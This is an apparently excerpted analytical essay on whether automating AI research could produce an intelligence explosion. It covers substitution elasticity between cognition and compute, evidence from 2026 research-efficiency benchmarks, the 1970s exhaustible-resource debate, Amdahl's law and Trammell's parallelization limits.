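A third case, which is harder to answer, is a hypothetical lab with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter guesses that this lab might progress ten times more slowly. If so, a lab whose staff think ten times faster and all match the best human researchers should perhaps progress ten times faster, because it would be surprising if the gains stopped exactly at the level of OpenAI's present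 staff.

A CES function doesn't have this symmetry. With σ = 0.7 and equal shares, cutting cognition tenfold makes research about four times slower, while raising it tenfold makes research only 2.4 times faster. These diminishing returns don't require a coincidence about today's staff.

Davidson still says this case is probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. If σ is very low, the slow-thinking staff should have more chips than they can use. But they could probably use extra chips to search automatically through model designs, or to run every trial at a larger scale. Evolution produced intelligence through a huge number of trials with hardly any thought. A defender of low σ would have to claim that extra compute is useless to such a lab, which Davidson considers possible but implausible.

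### A record that runs in the other direction

Even if raw compute is the right measure and σ was about 2.5, the historical record would be weak evidence about a takeoff, because the ratio of cognition to experiments fell over those years and would rise in a takeoff.

Suppose σ is 2.5 at every input ratio below today's and 0.5 at every ratio above it. An economist with perfect records would find that the inputs were strong substitutes throughout the past 13 years. Yet if the inputs have equal shares today, unlimited cognition could at most double the pace of research.

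The commenter considers something similar "somewhat plausible". In this version, more compute always speeds up progress, because the same staff can run bigger trials. Extra labour multiplies that progress only up to a limit, because researchers can only improve the design of each trial so much. Compute can then be a bottleneck over a wide range where labour can't. The commenter doubts that the limit is as low as ten times today's pace.

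Measuring research inputs by near-frontier experiments changes both the elasticity estimate and the direction in which the input ratio has moved. If Davidson's guesses are right, cognition per near-frontier experiment has risen between 10- and 100-fold, or three to seven doublings, and it would also rise in a takeoff. This would be the most useful historical evidence available if anyone knew how many such experiments the labs had run, but Whitfill and Wu had to assume the number.

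### Better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The input ratio might also rise more slowly in a takeoff than forecasters usually assume. Forethought points out that compute matters because it lets labs run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The chips can also run more AI researchers, so both inputs grow.

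Suppose each 1% improvement in algorithms provides 1% more cognition and a% more experiments. The ratio of cognition to experiments then rises by only (1 − a)%. The table shows research speed after better algorithms have raised cognition a millionfold, with a substitution elasticity (σ) of 0.7 and equal starting shares.

| a | Increase in experiments | Input ratio | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
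| 0 | None | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 32-fold | 32,000 | 155 |
| 0.5 | 1,000-fold | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| 1 | 1,000,000-fold | 1 | 1,000,000 |

σ can therefore matter less than *a*. If *a* is 1, the mix of inputs never changes, so there is no need to extrapolate σ.

Evidence about the value of a is limited. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the main stage of training, have improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. If experiments benefit at the slower rate and the cost of AI thinking falls at the faster rate, a is about 0.44. This is a rough guess, partly because the estimates are for training models, not running them.

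Near-frontier experiments complicate this argument too. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms increase the effective compute for experiments and for frontier training by the same proportion. If a lab uses that gain to build more capable models, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. It could instead stop making its largest models more capable for a while and use the gain to run more experiments. Its AI researchers would then need less compute but would be no smarter.

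Forethought doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential. Over the past ten years, training runs grew faster than total compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. But the number of researchers also grew, which may have made up for the scarcer experiments. Another commenter notes that a single lab could still run hundreds of trials at 0.1% of frontier scale, even if the world ran fewer.

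Better algorithms also affect the estimate of σ. In one check, Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price of compute and found σ = 0.89 with raw compute, which would make the inputs weak complements. Whitfill explained that the adjustment assumes algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, so effective compute has become cheaper much faster than chips.

But the equation Whitfill gives for this check adjusts only the price of compute, not the quantity. If better algorithms let each chip do more work, effective compute per researcher has risen as well. Suppose algorithms improved 1,000-fold at the invented lab, where σ was about 2.5. Adjusting only the price gives σ = 0.59, while adjusting both price and quantity gives 1.36. The full adjustment brings an estimate that starts above 1 closer to 1, but can't push it below 1. The figure of 0.89 is therefore poor evidence that thinking and raw compute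 are complements.

### What changed in 2026

Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, before AI did much of the labs' thinking. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for a family of models, reports a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for coding inference.

The share must have started below 1%, because it can't exceed 100%. Suppose it rose from 0.1% to 10% at a lab that spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute and the rest on staff. Spending on cognition (staff plus AI inference) would then rise only from about 33% to 40% of the budget.

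The figure is weak evidence about σ, which measures substitution between cognition and experiments. AI systems that write code mostly take over or speed up work that people used to do, so they substitute one kind of cognition for another. The models also improved during those six months, and a lab would probably use more of a better tool whatever the value of σ. OpenAI itself cautions that adoption figures don't measure research progress.

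*TasteVal* is more relevant to the question because it measures how much researchers achieve with scarce compute. Jaffe and Sherburn's main result is that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts. This result concerns the quality of researchers, so it would raise the ceiling 2.3-fold but leaves σ unknown.

A smaller test in the same study varied how much reasoning one model did. Claude Opus 5.0 was 0.58 times as efficient with compute as the experts at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 times as efficient at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then kept the model from idling during experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) or the experiment had finished. This made it 1.38 times as efficient as it was at the highest setting and raised total cost by 53%, but the 95% confidence interval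 of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain.

These results suggest that extra thinking can replace some computing time. Estimating σ would also require knowing how quickly the savings shrink as thinking increases, which a few settings with such wide intervals can't show. A follow-up could give the same model many different amounts of thinking and chip time, then find which combinations reach the same score.

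The tasks may also make the substitution look easier than it is at a frontier lab. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, as it often is in real research, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. Four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a major component new to the literature, though the human experts' submissions had none either. So there is no sign yet, on these tasks, of AI systems inventing the thought-intensive research methods that could raise σ.

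Thinking can replace a trial completely when a researcher can predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. However, all these experiments ran on a single chip, and a lab would save far more by predicting the result of a trial near the frontier.

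## What theory can say about extreme input ratios

Nobody has data on a lab that has today's chips but a thousand times as much thinking. But physics or logic might determine what happens as the input ratio goes to infinity, and a forecaster could then reason backwards from that limit. Economists tried this in a long dispute over natural resources, which also depended on the value of σ at ratios nobody had observed.

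### Growth with a dwindling resource

In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international think tank, sponsored a book predicting that growth would soon end because the world would run out of resources. Economists replied that it had overlooked the possibility of replacing oil and metals with capital such as machinery. In 1974 Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta with Geoffrey Heal published models of an economy that depends on a resource with a fixed stock. To make the stock last forever, the economy must use less and less of it, so the ratio of capital to resource use rises without limit. In the analogy to AI research, capital corresponds to cognition and the resource corresponds to experiments.

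If σ is above 1, the economy can produce without the resource, so running out of it needn't stop growth.

At σ = 1, the economy always needs some of the resource. Suppose capital's share of income is 30%, the resource's share is 10%, and the economy adds the same amount of capital every year. Each time capital doubles, the economy can cut resource use to one-eighth and still produce the same output, because 2^0.3 × (1/8)^0.1 = 1. Resource use then falls so fast that the total over all future years is finite, so a finite stock can last forever. With the shares reversed, each doubling of capital allows a cut of only about a fifth. Total use then has no limit, and any stock eventually runs out. This is why Solow's model allows constant consumption forever only if capital's share is larger than the resource's. Stiglitz added population growth and technical progress, and found that consumption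 per person could grow.

A lab doesn't use up its chips by running experiments, so this condition on shares has no direct counterpart in AI research.

If σ is constant and below 1, output per unit of the resource has a ceiling, given by the same formula as the ceiling on research speed. A finite stock then allows only finite output over all time. Petith (2002) reviews the dispute in *The Possibility of Continuous Growth with Exhaustible Resources* and reports that Dasgupta and Heal saw no way to avoid doom in this case.

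That total can still be enormous. Suppose the resource accounts for 10% of costs, reserves cover 100 years of current use, and every other input can grow without limit. Total future output can then be at most 1,000 times this year's output if σ = 0.5, about 21,500 times if σ = 0.7, and 100 billion times if σ = 0.9. In theory, none of these three economies can sustain today's output forever, but only the first would reach its limit within a few thousand years.

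By Petith's account, Dasgupta and Heal thought the evidence of the time put σ above 1, but that nobody could know its value at ratios outside the historical range. In their 1979 book they cautioned against extrapolating. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a leading critic of the optimists, agreed that statistical methods couldn't estimate σ for the distant future. Stiglitz thought such methods could be informative only about the next 25 to 100 years. He was optimistic about that period because, if resources were becoming scarce and σ was below 1, they should have been taking a growing share of spending, and they weren't.

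### What conservation of mass implies

The pessimists turned to physics instead. Baumgärtner (2003), in *The Inada conditions for material resource inputs reconsidered*, starts from the fact that matter entering a factory must leave it in either the product or the waste:

material used = c × output + material in waste

Output here is in kilograms, and c is the smallest fraction of the product's weight that the material can make up. Because waste can't be negative, output per kilogram of material can't exceed 1/c. If each kilogram of product must contain at least 100 grams of a metal, one kilogram of the metal can yield at most ten kilograms of product. For iron screws c is 1, so a kilogram of iron makes at most a kilogram of screws.

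This limit holds whatever σ an economist has measured. Suppose a screw factory buys better machines and cuts its waste from half of its iron to a fifth. Someone who studied the factory over those years might find σ well above 1. But output per kilogram of iron can rise by only another quarter, and after that more machines save no iron.

Many growth models instead assume the Inada conditions, under which an input's marginal product rises without limit as the input becomes scarce and falls to zero as it becomes abundant. Baumgärtner cites a proof by Barelli and de Abreu Pessôa that these conditions force a production function to become Cobb–Douglas at extreme ratios. A modeller who adopts them for convenience therefore assumes that σ approaches 1. For a material input, conservation of mass rules out the first condition, because the marginal product can't exceed 1/c either.

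Baumgärtner then extends the argument to an economy with many resources and intermediate goods, and places no restriction on substitution among them. A limit still applies to every material in the final product, but not to materials the product doesn't contain, such as a catalyst, or to services, which have no mass.

The exception for services matters because economists measure output by its value, not its weight. As an economy accumulates capital, people can switch to goods that contain less material but are worth as much to them. Petith uses this point to argue that a vanishing quantity of resources might still support a constant standard of living. In 1980, Robert Ayres and S. Miller had tried to rule out such exceptions by measuring all inputs and outputs in available energy. Once the earth's minerals are gone, production in their model can't exceed the energy arriving from space. But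 they still measured output in physical units instead of by its value to people.

Such a limit is even harder to set for research. Experiments aren't physically part of a discovery the way iron is part of a screw, so no conservation law limits how much progress each experiment can produce.

### What the resource dispute settled

Petith concludes that the two camps had come to agree without noticing. By 1993 Dasgupta also believed that σ was below 1 when resources were very scarce relative to capital. Solow and Dasgupta now based their optimism mostly on replacing scarce resources with plentiful ones, as British ironmakers had replaced timber with coal. Dasgupta estimated that, with a few exceptions such as fossil fuels, the minerals in the earth's crust would last at least a million years at current rates of use.

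The remaining disagreement was about which period mattered. Stiglitz cared about the next century, while the pessimists' physical limits applied to a much more distant future. Solow replied that such a horizon was too long to be of practical interest. The physical arguments gave good reason to expect an eventual limit on material output, but they couldn't show whether resources would hold back growth within a hundred years.

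More than four decades after the dispute began, economists still disagreed about σ even at input ratios they could observe. Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2018), in *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?*, list estimates of the elasticity between capital and energy that range from slightly below zero to 3.78. They consider most estimates of substitution for natural resources unreliable and find only two studies reasonably sound. One covers Canadian metal and cement makers and estimates this elasticity at below 0.7.

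Petith also suggests a way to combine theory with data. In a preliminary model, firms choose among technologies in which higher productivity comes with a lower σ, and over time σ moves towards either 0 or 1. If economists saw σ converging to one of these values, they would have some evidence about its value outside the range of their data. That evidence would be only as reliable as the model, however, which doesn't yet include an exhaustible stock.

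### What follows without any value for σ

Standard production theory does say something about a ratio of a thousand, even if σ is completely unknown. With experiments fixed, extra cognition never reduces output, and each extra unit adds no more than the one before. The speed-up Y at an input ratio of R must therefore satisfy

1 ≤ Y ≤ 1 + s₀(R − 1)

where s₀ is cognition's share today. If that share is one-third, a thousandfold increase in cognition makes research between 1 and 334 times as fast, and a millionfold increase makes it between 1 and about 333,000 times as fast. Research reaches the upper limit if thinking can replace experiments at a fixed rate forever, and stays at the lower limit if extra thinking is useless without more experiments. These limits cover more researchers of the same quality, since better researchers might bring increasing gains.

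Any narrower range needs another assumption. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, the ceiling set by human labour follows from assuming that σ stays at 0.61 as the input ratio goes to infinity, so the ceiling can't be evidence for that assumption. A limit argument adds information about the production function only if it comes from outside that function.

### Replacing an experiment with thought

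Forethought describes such an argument, which it credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. An experiment on a neural network is a long series of calculations. With an unlimited number of AI researchers, a lab could have them do those calculations in their heads and would need no chips for experiments. Cognition could then replace compute completely, so the ceiling implied by a constant σ below 1 can't be strictly correct. Forethought calls this a toy example and says it wouldn't be feasible in practice.

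A rough calculation shows how high the ratio of researchers to chips must be before the effect matters. Suppose a chip does 10^15 operations a second, and a researcher working by hand does one every ten seconds. Replacing one chip would then take 10^16 researchers. A lab with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments would need 10^18 times as many researchers, or about sixty doublings, to match those chips. After a millionfold increase, all its researchers together could do only a ten-millionth of one chip's work.

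AI researchers could do arithmetic faster than people, but they also run on chips. If a model uses a trillion operations to write one word, it needs at least that many to work out a single multiplication in words. The lab would get far more from the same chips by running the experiment on them directly. So the argument rules out a strict ceiling as the ratio goes to infinity, but it gives no reason to think σ is higher at a ratio of a thousand or a million.

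Forethought takes the example as one reason to treat values of ρ very close to 0 as seriously as the economists' estimates. The example alone doesn't support that, because a function can keep ρ at −0.4 for the first fifty doublings and still lose its ceiling later. A more useful kind of substitution would be predicting an experiment's result without performing every step, for instance by proving that one algorithm needs fewer operations than another. The infinite case doesn't show how often researchers could do this.

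The argument also doesn't work for physical experiments with unknown outcomes. If the existing evidence fits two theories about how a drug affects the body, thinking longer won't show which is true, and someone has to test the drug. This is less of a problem for AI research, because the code, data and random numbers together determine the result of a training run. But a lab can't work out from these how the public will use a new model, or what information is missing from its data. Suppose such tests account for 5% of research costs and their number stays fixed. If σ between them and everything else is 0.7, research can never run more than about 1,100 times as fast as it does today. This ceiling would hardly matter for a thirtyfold speed-up, but it would rule out the most extreme forecasts.

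### Experiments that have to wait for one another

Experiments would take time even if they were free. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could finish in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and use the results to decide what to try next. Similarly, each step of an AI training run depends on the previous one. More chips allow more runs at once but don't remove this dependence. Unlimited researchers working through the steps in their heads couldn't remove it either, and they would probably take much longer over each step than a chip does.

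A lab also can't avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once. Trammell considers models with ten trillion parameters, each of which can take only two values. Storing every such model with today's technology would require a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe.

Computer scientists describe the effect of unavoidable waiting with Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to people working with AI. Let f be the fraction of a project's time that goes to steps nobody can speed up by adding workers, and suppose n times as many workers divide the rest perfectly. The speed-up is

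1/[f + (1 − f)/n]

As n grows without limit, this approaches 1/f.

| Share of time in sequential steps | Workers ×1,000 | Workers ×1,000,000 | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

Amdahl's law is a CES function with σ = 0.5, in which the speed of the sequential steps is the fixed input. The constant σ follows from adding up time, not from fitting a curve to data. The law is therefore useful at a ratio of a thousand, as long as the lab knows f and the project divides into sequential and parallel work.

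The answer changes if the lab takes on more work instead of finishing one project sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions this counterpoint, known as Gustafson's law. If sequential steps take a tenth of the time and the lab fills the rest with work for all its researchers, a thousandfold increase in researchers lets it do about 900 times as much work in the same time. Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of about 10. Which law fits AI research better depends on whether most discoveries have to build on other recent ones or can come from separate projects.

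The length of each research round sets another limit. Forethought names fixed compute and months-long training runs as the two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. To achieve the 100,000-fold improvement in Forethought's definition within a year, a lab with three-month rounds must improve its algorithms about 18-fold per round. With weekly rounds it needs about 25% per round, and with daily rounds about 3%. Months-long rounds would therefore make an explosion very hard, whatever the value of σ, while daily rounds would constrain it far less. The strength of this limit depends largely on how much a lab can learn from short trials between its large training runs.

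### Trammell's moving ceiling

Standard growth models have no such limit on speed. Their exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, but it stays constant as the number of researchers grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = ¾, so a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress 178 times as fast at a given level of technology, and a millionfold increase makes it about 32,000 times as fast. With enough researchers, the formula allows any amount of progress in five minutes. The paper notes one alternative, in which AI researchers take the most easily divided tasks first, so λ falls as their number grows.

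Trammell instead adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. Examples include systems for coordinating AI agents and simulators that allow parallel testing. If F is the raw research effort and P is the most effort that today's tools can use, then

effective research effort = min(F, P)

Trammell has also proposed a smoother form, a CES function with negative ρ that combines research inputs with the current quality of software. Using P for the second input and w for its weight, we can write it as

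effective research effort = [(1 − w)F^ρ + wP^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Effective effort can't exceed w^(1/ρ) × P, however large F becomes. This is the usual ceiling formula, except that the ceiling rises as P improves.

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P grows at least as fast as research inputs, the usual predictions still hold. If P grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If P grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing an explosion.

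These cases differ less over a finite range than at infinity. Suppose research has just reached the limit set by P, algorithms are improving 2.7-fold a year, and each 1% improvement in algorithms raises raw effort by 1%. Suppose also ideas get harder to find at the rate b = 0.4, with λ = 1. The table shows how many years a given total improvement would take.

| Rise in P from 1% better algorithms | Long-run result | Years to a 1,000-fold improvement | Years to a 1,000,000-fold improvement |
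|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Explosion at the usual speed | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.7% | Slower explosion | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.4% | Steady exponential growth | 6.9 | 13.8 |

In the first two cases, progress mathematically becomes infinite at a finite date, but in the third it does not. Even so, the slowest case takes only about four times as long as the fastest to reach a thousandfold improvement.

The function doesn't determine how large P is today. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers and other inputs has usually held back research more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, past data mostly come from periods when F was below P, and they can't show how far below. Suppose today's tools could make use of 50 times the current effort. In the simple version of the function, a lab could increase its effort 50-fold without seeing any sign of the limit, but any further increase would achieve nothing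 until its tools improved.

The limit for AI researchers may be much higher than for people. In human teams, the communication burden grows with the square of the number of members, a rule known as Brooks's law. Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share all their records, so Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time jump in P. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr.

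A lab could measure some of this directly. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as the NanoGPT training contest, and comparing their progress over the same period. The results would show when extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. The contest's history could also help show whether past improvements had to come in sequence because each depended on the last, or work independently and so could have been found all at once. Because the problem is small, a lab could afford to test a group a thousand times larger than the first one, although the result might not carry over to research that needs large training runs.
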